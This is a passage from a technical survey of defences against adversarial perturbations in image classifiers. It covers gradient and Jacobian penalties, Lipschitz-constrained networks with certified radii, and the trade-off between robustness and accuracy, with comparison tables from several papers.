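L(x + v) ≤ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖ + ω(ε)

Here ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation when the perturbation is no larger than ε. For a smooth loss, it grows with the curvature and with the square of ε. Doubling ε therefore doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term, so penalising the gradient protects best against small perturbations.

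A small gradient does not guarantee robustness, because the inequality also requires the loss to start well below the level at which the label changes and the curvature to be small. For example, multiplying the three-pixel classifier's logits by 1,000 makes the gradient vanish, so the straight-line formula predicts no rise in loss. But the perturbation that FGSM found before the multiplication raises the loss from 0 to 300.

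### Computing the penalty

Updating the weights requires second derivatives, because the penalty is itself computed from a gradient. Double backpropagation runs one backward pass to get the input gradient, then differentiates that calculation with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM roughly tripled it.

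Finlay and Oberman avoid the second derivative by measuring the slope with a small step. They compute the input gradient, turn it into a direction d of length one, and compare the loss at two points:

‖∇ₓL‖₂² ≈ ((L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h)²

Holding the vector d fixed while updating the weights means that ordinary backpropagation is enough. For an L1 penalty, d is the vector of the gradient's signs, scaled to length one. On CIFAR-10 networks, this method was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

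They argue that the method also discourages curvature, because the slope measured between two points includes some of the curvature between them. This effect is probably limited to a small neighbourhood, because their step h was 0.01 in the Euclidean norm, whereas changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a perturbation of about 1.7 in the same norm.

### Penalties on the loss or on every logit

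Some penalties apply to the network's Jacobian instead of the gradient of the loss. The Jacobian, J, is a table with a row for each class and a column for each pixel, and its entries say how fast each logit changes with each pixel. The loss gradient is a weighted mixture of its rows:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

where p contains the class probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

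The rows of the Jacobian can cancel when they are combined in the loss gradient, so this gradient may be small even when individual logits are very sensitive to the input. *ROAD* (2026) describes a similar problem in critics, networks that score images while another network learns to generate them. If a critic has n outputs, penalising the gradient of their average constrains only one of n directions in the output space, while penalising the full Jacobian constrains all of them.

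In principle, a network could also satisfy a loss-gradient penalty by inflating its logits, as distilled networks do. Multiplying the three-pixel classifier's logits by 1,000 removes the loss gradient at the example image, but it raises the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries from 14 to 14 million, so a Jacobian penalty would discourage it. Networks trained with a loss-gradient penalty don't seem to inflate their logits much, at least on MNIST, where Ross and Doshi-Velez found that theirs tended to give the wrong classes higher probabilities than the other networks did.

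Calculating the Jacobian exactly takes one backward pass per class, so designers usually estimate its size by multiplying it by a few random vectors, which takes one pass per vector.

### A rule that caps the accuracy cost

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the squared Euclidean penalty on MNIST, notMNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They compared a small convolutional network trained with this penalty with an undefended network, a distilled network and one trained on a mixture of ordinary images and FGSM images at ε = 0.3.

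They tried a range of values for λ. Among the models that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy on validation images (images held back for such choices), they chose the one that best resisted FGSM images made with another network. If normal accuracy is 99%, the rule accepts nothing below 96.03%, so the loss on validation images can't exceed 2.97 points. Because this limit is set before training, a small loss of accuracy is not a finding about the defence. The experiment only shows how much robustness the defence can provide within the limit. Here the limit seldom mattered, because clean accuracy tended not to differ significantly between models.

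On FGSM images made with other networks, the penalised network was generally the most accurate for perturbations above 0.3. At 0.3 and below, adversarial training was sometimes slightly better. But FGSM images made with the penalised network's own gradient fooled it and all the other networks about equally well. The results therefore show much more resistance to transferred attacks, which the rule had selected for, than to white-box attacks.

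Ross and Doshi-Velez argued that accuracy understates what the penalty achieved, because many perturbations that fooled the penalised network also made the image look like the wrong class to people. They showed 11 people 30 altered images each. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network and 2.0% of those made to fool the undefended one. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Although the difference was larger on MNIST, people there still didn't choose the attacker's target for more than 80% of the images that fooled the penalised network.

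Setting λ too high damages the classifier. In the SVHN tests, the most heavily penalised networks had the same accuracy on ordinary and attacked images, which suggests that they hardly responded to the image. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Near an image x, a network made of linear pieces computes Jx + b, where J is the Jacobian and b contains a constant offset for each class. If training keeps the offsets small, only Jx can separate the correct class from the others by a clear margin, so the Jacobian can't be zero.

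Designers can also vary λ during training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that a regulariser with standard fixed settings improved robustness but left test accuracy 1–2% below the original model's. The paper's method instead adjusts λ at every training step.

### CIFAR-10 and the evidence against masking

Finlay and Oberman compared two values of λ with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For the penalty, they used the squared L1 norm of the gradient, which suits attacks limited in the maximum norm. They attacked 1,000 images. The table gives accuracies converted from their error rates.

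| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64% | 29.18% | 1.06% | 2.1 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55% | 75.08% | 29.59% | 5.2 hours |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98% | 81.53% | 41.31% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.83% | 83.20% | 46.10% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.67% | 77.14% | 53.98% | 12.1 hours |

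The penalty clearly works, but raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increases the loss of clean accuracy from 2.1 to 4.7 points. Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training, which they say is about 5% ahead. That figure is right for the network trained at 2/255, but the one trained at 8/255 leads by 12.7 points at the larger limit. The 2/255 network also has higher clean accuracy than the λ = 1 network and higher robust accuracy at both limits, although its 1.7-point lead at 2/255 could be sampling error. The penalty's advantage in this comparison was that training took half as long.

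Applied to the test accuracies, a 97% rule would require at least 92.77% clean accuracy, which would exclude the λ = 1 network and the one trained at 8/255 from this comparison. Robust accuracy at 8/255 would then be 29.59% for the penalty and 46.10% for adversarial training.

Finlay and Oberman knew that a defence based on small gradients would raise suspicions of gradient masking, so they ran four attacks, including one that uses no gradient, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. PGD found the smallest perturbation for most images, but the other attacks did better on a significant minority. AutoAttack, which did not exist yet, would probably have lowered the robust accuracies somewhat.

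They also estimated ω(ε) by sampling and used it to calculate a bound on the error rate under any attack. This is weaker evidence than a proven bound, because for the λ = 1 network at 8/255 the estimated bound was 55.30%, but their own attacks produced an error rate of 58.69%. They acknowledge that the estimate fails on some images and call it heuristic.

A better argument comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and yields a guarantee that holds against every attack up to a certain size. Smoothing guaranteed correct labels within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 for 53% of images when the network was trained with the squared Euclidean penalty at λ = 1, compared with 10% for the undefended network. Masking can't produce such a guarantee. However, the guarantee applies to the averaged predictions. Networks trained specifically for smoothing also did better,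 reaching 60% and 74%.

### Smooth activations and ImageNet

Nobody had made the penalty competitive on ImageNet until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, applied it to a Swin Transformer, a modern network that processes an image in patches. They penalised the unsquared L1 norm and used double backpropagation:

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

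with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Dividing the objective by 0.8 gives a penalty of 1.5 · (ε/σ), so to first order this is one-step adversarial training at 6/255.

They compared it with a leading form of adversarial training that uses three PGD steps. Both methods started from a network trained on ordinary images. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

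| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The input-gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 7.0 for adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and each training step took 63% as long.

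The penalised network's shortfall grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. A curvature term that grows with the square of ε would produce this pattern, although the adversarially trained network may also have an advantage at 4/255 because it was trained at that limit. Further measurements support the curvature explanation. At the original images, both networks' gradients had an average Euclidean length of 0.31, but the penalised network's gradient and curvature rose faster along the path from the original image to the attacked one.

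Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also raised the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowered the ordinary loss's weight to 0.6. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points to 52.48%, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. Applying the penalty to images perturbed with PGD instead of ordinary images raised robust accuracy to 56.49%, slightly above that of adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was 76.62%.

Two checks provide evidence against gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples made with the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under PGD on its own gradient.

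One-step adversarial training with FGSM did less well in the same setting. After 57 passes through the training data, its network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. The penalised network showed no such collapse, although the two objectives agree to first order. A plausible reason is that the penalty measures the slope at the image itself, while FGSM training uses the loss at a single distant point, so the network can learn to lower the loss there and leave it high between that point and the image.

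### Why ReLU networks failed

Most older image classifiers use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape, but with a smooth bend instead of a corner. To isolate the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet with each activation. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

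| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Changing the activation function raised the robust accuracy of models trained with the gradient penalty by more than 23 points and their clean accuracy by more than 43 points, but it hardly affected adversarially trained models.

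The penalty can miss a steep rise in a ReLU unit's output close to the training input. Suppose the unit's output is max(0, 10(x − 0.55)) and the pixel x is 0.5. The output and its slope are both zero, so the penalty is zero too, but if an attacker raises x to 0.6, the output rises to 0.5. With GELU in place of ReLU, the slope at 0.5 is already about 1.3, so the penalty is positive and training can reduce the rise.

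ReLU also interferes with training. Lowering the penalty by gradient descent requires computing how each unit's slope changes with the weights. A ReLU's slope is constant except at the corner, where it jumps, so the derivative does not show when a small update will switch a unit on and suddenly enlarge the input gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on the penalty is not guaranteed to work in such a network. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses GELU for a related reason. Its training objective penalises the curvature of each logit, and in a ReLU network this curvature is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty would vanish.

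The method can still work with ReLU, which Finlay and Oberman used in their CIFAR-10 networks. Their finite-difference approximation may have helped, because it compares the loss at two points and can capture an abrupt change in slope between them. The optimiser also matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed at the required penalty strength without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, which may explain some earlier poor results.

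### Gradients that follow edges

The gradients of robust networks are smaller and also look different. An ordinary Swin Transformer's gradients resemble noise and tend to be largest in flat regions of the image, while those of the penalised and adversarially trained networks follow the edges of objects. The correlation between gradient size and edge strength, on logarithmic scales, was −0.44 for the ordinary network and 0.57 for the two robust ones.

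Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this pattern could itself produce robustness by rewarding a network for aligning the gradients of its logits with image edges, without penalising their size. Robust accuracy at 4/255 reached 35.02%, far above zero, with a clean accuracy of 76.80%. However, this method lowers clean accuracy slightly more than the ordinary penalty does and gives much less protection. A version that aligned only the absolute values of the gradient failed, because the network learned gradients that followed the edges but flipped sign rapidly from pixel to pixel.

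### The same penalty on CIFAR-10

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.38% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.74% | 46.66% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 69.81% | 48.85% | 42.05% |

The penalised network is 7.9 points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained network and 2.45 points less robust. Both networks are about 7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, so PGD does not appear to overestimate robustness more for the penalised network than for the adversarially trained one.

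The baselines are weak, however. The undefended network is about 6 points less accurate than usual and trained for only 50 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the defended networks, so the accuracy losses of 11.6 and 19.6 points would be larger against a better baseline. The adversarially trained network is 17.3 points less accurate on clean images and 2.0 points less robust under AutoAttack than the one Mądry and colleagues released. The table also gives its training limit as 4, which is half the limit used in the test if it means 4/255.

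Even one-step adversarial training can do better. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 79.81% clean accuracy and 42.43% under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a version designed to avoid the collapse that affects FGSM training. Both of these stronger results come from larger networks, so they don't prove that the penalty is inferior, but they suggest that its 7.9-point advantage in clean accuracy depends heavily on the baseline chosen for comparison.

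### Jacobian and layer-wise penalties since 2025

More recent penalties have preserved clean accuracy, but their designers have tested them with much weaker attacks or none at all. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of measuring the full Jacobian. The paper's own penalty is based on the largest combined effect that any single pixel value has on the logits, whereas a Frobenius penalty adds up the squares of all the entries.

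They tested the penalties on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and only two steps of PGD. The undefended network had 75.5% clean accuracy and 11.7% accuracy under attack. The Frobenius penalty gave 75.7% and 13.3%. Their own penalty raised accuracy under attack to 14.5%, and a version that updated the penalty only once every 50 training steps improved clean accuracy by up to one percentage point. These penalties reduce clean accuracy little, if at all, but they leave the network with very little robustness even to a weak attack. The penalties that gave substantial robustness on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were strong enough to lower clean accuracy by several percentage points.

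*Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (Martnishn and Anderson, 2026) penalises the derivatives of every layer's output. An input-gradient penalty constrains only the gradient of the whole network, so one layer may amplify a perturbation as long as later layers reduce it. The method tracks the layer derivatives during the forward pass, which avoids double backpropagation, and uses learned polynomials as activations.

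On MNIST, the penalty lowered the clean accuracy of the paper's largest ReLU network from 97.97% to 97.24%. The average input gradient fell by about a fifth, and the 99th percentile fell by more than half, from 3.63 to 1.68. The paper also reports that its method controls large gradients better than an ordinary input-gradient penalty, but the ordinary penalty was probably too weak for a fair comparison, since the average gradient in the smallest polynomial network was 0.224 both with and without it.

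On CIFAR-10, they replaced the final part of a small convolutional network with their design. Clean accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%, slightly higher than the standard version's in all three training runs. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy was only 1.04 points higher, with a reported spread of 0.6 points. They do not give the accuracies themselves. The polynomial activations changed along with the penalty, so even this small gain may not come from the penalty.

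Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, tested a simpler layer-wise penalty across 960 training runs:

(1/K) · Σ φ′(zᵢ)² · ‖Wᵢ‖², summed over every unit in all K layers

Here φ′(zᵢ) is the slope of unit i's activation and Wᵢ contains the weights entering that unit. Each layer's penalty is therefore the sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian. On clean versions of image, text, table and heart-signal datasets, average accuracy was 77.61% with the penalty and 77.39% without it. Martnishn tested the networks on noisy data but did not attack them, and warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations.

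## Building networks with a limit on their slope

A gradient penalty makes steep slopes less likely, but it acts only at the training images and does not guarantee gentle slopes at new ones. Designers can instead build a network whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed rate anywhere. For each image, they can then calculate a distance within which no perturbation changes the predicted label. These distances are still small for colour photographs, and researchers disagree about whether limiting the slope has to lower clean accuracy.

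### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Here F(x) is the list of logits and both norms are Euclidean. In the three-pixel classifier, the logit of A has weights of 3, −2 and 1 and the logit of B never changes, so L = √(9 + 4 + 1), or about 3.74.

The Lipschitz constant L of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1. The constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

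The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to calculate, but it is often far above the network's actual maximum slope. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, which is a slope of 1. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, calculated a bound for a small ordinary network that was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find.

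### Layers that respect the limit

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix W by its spectral norm, so that no layer can lengthen a vector. Designers usually estimate the norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that W stretches most. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, warn that this estimate approaches the true norm from below. If the designer stops early, the calculated L is too low and the guarantee overstates the network's robustness.

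Spectral normalisation controls only the direction that a layer stretches most. The layer may shrink all the others, so a deep network can end up much flatter than its limit allows, with small gaps between its logits. An orthogonal layer, for which WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector. Designers can add a penalty on WᵀW − I, which makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. They can also train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it to an orthogonal one with a formula such as exp(θ − θᵀ), or start with orthogonal weights and allow only updates that keep them orthogonal.

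A network's slope also depends on its activations. ReLU discards negative values, so many designers replace it with a function that preserves the length of its input, such as one that sorts the values in small groups. Polynomial activations have no maximum slope, so normalising the weights does not limit the slope of a network that uses them. On MNIST, Martnishn and Anderson applied spectral normalisation to a small ReLU network, which reduced its largest input gradient from 5.30 to 1.08 and its clean accuracy from 96.33% to 94.70%. When they normalised a network of the same size with polynomial activations, clean accuracy hardly changed, but the largest gradient was still 18.1. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, also have no global slope limit.

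### From margin to certified radius

Let m be the gap between the largest logit and the second largest. (The margin in the discussion of saturation compared the correct logit with all the wrong ones combined.) A perturbation δ can change the list of logits by a vector of length at most L‖δ‖. To change the label, it has to close the gap between the winning logit and some other one. It does this fastest by lowering the winner and raising the other by equal amounts, leaving the remaining logits alone. Each of the two then moves by at most L‖δ‖/√2, so the gap closes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change if

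‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this result for networks of any depth. Once L is known, computing the radius requires only the logits the network already produces. Brau and colleagues give a general form for other norms, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also covers. In the maximum norm, √2 becomes 2.

With a margin of m = 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the certified radius is 0.5/1.414, or about 0.35. Certified results on CIFAR-10 usually allow perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, so the prediction for this image is certified at that limit. Any margin above 0.20 would be enough.

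A Euclidean limit of 36/255 restricts the attacker much more than the usual maximum-norm limit of 8/255, which allows a Euclidean change about 12 times as large. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest change allowed under the Euclidean limit changes each value by about two-thirds of a grey level.

A margin does not measure robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is also known. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, yet a perturbation of about 0.07 reached the decision boundary. On the same image, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

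### Why saturation does not help

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 made FGSM fail, but it does not change the certified radius, because it multiplies both m and L by 1,000. For the three-pixel classifier, the radius is 0.3/(1.414 × 3.74) = 0.057 before the scaling and 300/(1.414 × 3,740) = 0.057 after.

Dividing a network's logits by 1,000 makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller, but every adversarial example still works. A low Lipschitz constant alone is therefore no better evidence of robustness than a small gradient, which is why Tsuzuku and colleagues object to defences that control the constant but ignore the margin.

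### Does the limit remove needed flexibility?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued in 2018 that networks with Lipschitz-based defences can't represent some functions that a good classifier may need. The concern is plausible because a network with a limited slope can't change its output sharply between two similar images of different classes.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, reply that a classifier needs only the right order of logits, not a sharp change in their values. Dividing the outputs of any ordinary network g by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network f = g/L with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Because f gives every image the same label as g does, it has the same accuracy. They also trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, a task that requires an extremely complicated decision boundary.

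The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy, because the rescaled network is exactly as easy to attack as the original. The limit by itself therefore doesn't lower accuracy or give any protection. Any loss of accuracy comes from training for wide margins under the limit. Whether a network can have both wide margins and high accuracy depends partly on how far apart the classes are.

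Béthune and colleagues control this trade-off by multiplying the logits by a constant τ before the softmax. A high τ has the same effect as a low temperature T in distillation. At τ = 1, a two-class margin of 0.5 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.47, so training still pushes to widen the margins of images the network already gets right. At τ = 20, the loss on such an image is 0.00005, and training concentrates on images the network gets wrong or nearly wrong. A high τ thus favours accuracy. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average margin instead, and Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can do little better than chance even when the classes don't overlap.

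With a well-chosen loss, their small network with L = 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They attribute part of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the default τ = 1. But in their results, higher clean accuracy still comes with lower robustness, so tuning τ changes the balance between the two without removing the trade-off.

The theoretical case is weaker with finite data, because even if a function with the right boundary exists, training has to find it from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. When Béthune and colleagues trained on fractions of CIFAR-10, networks with a higher τ needed more images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy, while those with a low τ generalised well but stopped improving early. Their proof that training loss approaches test loss applies as the dataset grows without limit. They also bound the complexity of classifiers with a fixed margin,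 but the bound grows exponentially with the number of pixel values, so it is of little use for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072.

The rescaling argument is weaker still for practical networks, because it allows any function with L = 1, whereas a designer can use only functions that a chain of restricted layers can represent. According to Brau and colleagues, researchers have proved that some such networks can approximate every function with L = 1, but only when the network has a single output. One proof limits the weights in a norm other than the Euclidean one used for certificates. No such proof covers a ten-class network of orthogonal layers.

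### Early networks: Parseval and Lipschitz-margin training

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, moved each layer's weights closer to orthogonality after every training step. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.63% to 96.28%, and accuracy under FGSM also rose. They did not calculate certified radii or test a stronger attack.

Tsuzuku and colleagues tested the idea again on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, using 100 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their own method computes L during training and adds √2 · c · L to every wrong logit, so the correct logit has to exceed the others by enough to guarantee a radius of c. The table gives accuracy at different Euclidean limits.

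| Training | Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.31% | 72.38% | 20.98% | 2.02% |
| Parseval | 98.30% | 71.35% | 17.92% | 0.94% |
| Lipschitz-margin | 96.38% | 86.90% | 55.11% | 17.69% |

The Parseval network kept its accuracy but was no more robust. Tsuzuku and colleagues explain that its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the values between other layers, cancelled the limit on the weights. Their own method, which takes these layers into account, lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and more than doubled accuracy against attacks of size up to 0.5. The median certified radius on SVHN was still only about 0.03.

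The guarantees were much larger on 28-by-28-pixel images, almost certainly MNIST. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 with ordinary training to 1.02, so certified accuracy at a distance of 1.02 was about 50%. The new median radius was larger than 0.97, the median perturbation an attack needed to change the ordinary network's prediction.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2021

Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Both conditions are needed because a wrong prediction can also have a certified radius that large. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) instead uses the geometric mean of clean accuracy and the average certified radius.

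Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compared their design, LipNeXt, with earlier ones. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with one-pixel shifts of the image features and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The other rows show networks with orthogonal layers (Cayley and BRONet) or nearly orthogonal ones (AOL). "Generated" means training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
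|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

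Clean and certified accuracy have both risen a great deal since 2021, which means that a limit on slope need not reduce accuracy as much as it did in early networks. There is still a trade-off between the two, however. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy in the table and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among networks trained without generated images. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute that kind of drop to the small training set, and adding generated images raised both figures. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

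The best network has 92.7% clean accuracy, which is 2.3 points below the usual 95% for undefended networks and 6.8 points below the best undefended classifier in Bunzel's comparison. Measuring the loss fairly would require an undefended network trained on the same generated images. The loss is clearly larger on ImageNet, where the largest LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy, compared with 84.19% for the ordinary Swin Transformer in the gradient-penalty experiments. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 is 41.2%.

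### A lower bound, not a score under attack

An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the certified radius can be smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. For the example image, the three-pixel classifier's certified radius is 0.057, but the boundary is 0.3/3.74 = 0.080 away. The radius is smaller because the formula allows for a change in the logit of B that never happens. In the Lipschitz-margin network for 28-by-28 images, the smallest perturbation that an attack found was typically 1.72 times the certified radius.

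Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Suppose that, at the same norm and perturbation limit, one network has a certified accuracy of 60% and another keeps 70% accuracy under attack. The first may be truly robust on 75% of images and the second on 50%, so ranking them by these figures could put the worse network first. The comparison is conclusive only if the first network's certified accuracy exceeds the second's accuracy under attack. LipNeXt's 81.7% at a Euclidean limit of 36/255 and MeanSparse's 75.28% under AutoAttack at a maximum-norm limit of 8/255 also differ in norm and limit, so they can't be used to rank the two networks.

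A lower bound is valid only if the software calculates it correctly. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, but more images had adversarial examples within that distance than the code had left uncertified. LipNeXt's guarantees also depend on rounding, because its designers train it in the 16-bit format bf16 and approximate the orthogonal updates. They restore exact orthogonality after each pass through the training data, so the remaining error is probably small, but the theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

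## Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Strong gradient penalties, wide margins under a slope limit, and adversarial training all make networks more robust to attack but lower their clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about why. Some have proved that the loss is unavoidable for certain kinds of data. Others blame a shortage of training images, the training methods, or the usual definition of robustness. Nobody has shown that the loss is unavoidable for CIFAR-10, and training large networks on generated images has made it much smaller there.

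### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average small even after an attacker has raised the loss on every image as far as the perturbation limit allows. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, write this goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where E is the average over the training images and δ is the perturbation. The two parts alternate during training. PGD first approximates the maximum with the weights held fixed, and the optimiser then changes the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Ten PGD steps require ten extra gradients for every update, so training takes many times longer than usual.

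Against a linear model such as the three-pixel classifier, the attacker can move the logit by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so every weight adds to the attacker's reach. Adversarial training therefore keeps a weight only if its pixel helps classification more than the attacker can hurt it by changing that pixel. This removes weakly informative pixels, and clean accuracy falls if many of them were useful together.

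Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how adversarial training affects clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 92.20% with ordinary training and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% with adversarial training at perturbation sizes of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Filling half of each training batch with ordinary images raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

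### TRADES and its curve

Rearranging the conversion between clean accuracy A, robust accuracy R and attack success rate s separates the images that a network mislabels from the start from those whose correct label the attacker changes:

1 − R = (1 − A) + A·s

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built TRADES on this split. Its objective has one term for each kind of failure:

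L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term rewards correct labels on ordinary images. The second rewards the network for giving an image x and its worst perturbed version x′ the same output, whether or not that output is correct. The search for x′ starts from a slightly perturbed copy of x, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the second term's gradient is zero.

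The weight 1/λ sets the balance. Near zero it gives ordinary training. If it is very large, the network can do well by giving every image the same output. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with a range of weights, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
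| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increase in the weight, from 0.1 to 0.2, lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2. The last increase, from 3 to 5, lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On MNIST, at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy varies by just 0.25 points across the whole range of weights.

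These robust accuracies were measured before AutoAttack was released and are probably somewhat too high. Some TRADES settings also mask gradients, a problem that *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines.

The curve describes one method applied to one network, so a different method may do better on both measures. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) reports a family of training losses that beat TRADES on both clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy in every setting tested.

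### Data for which the cost is unavoidable

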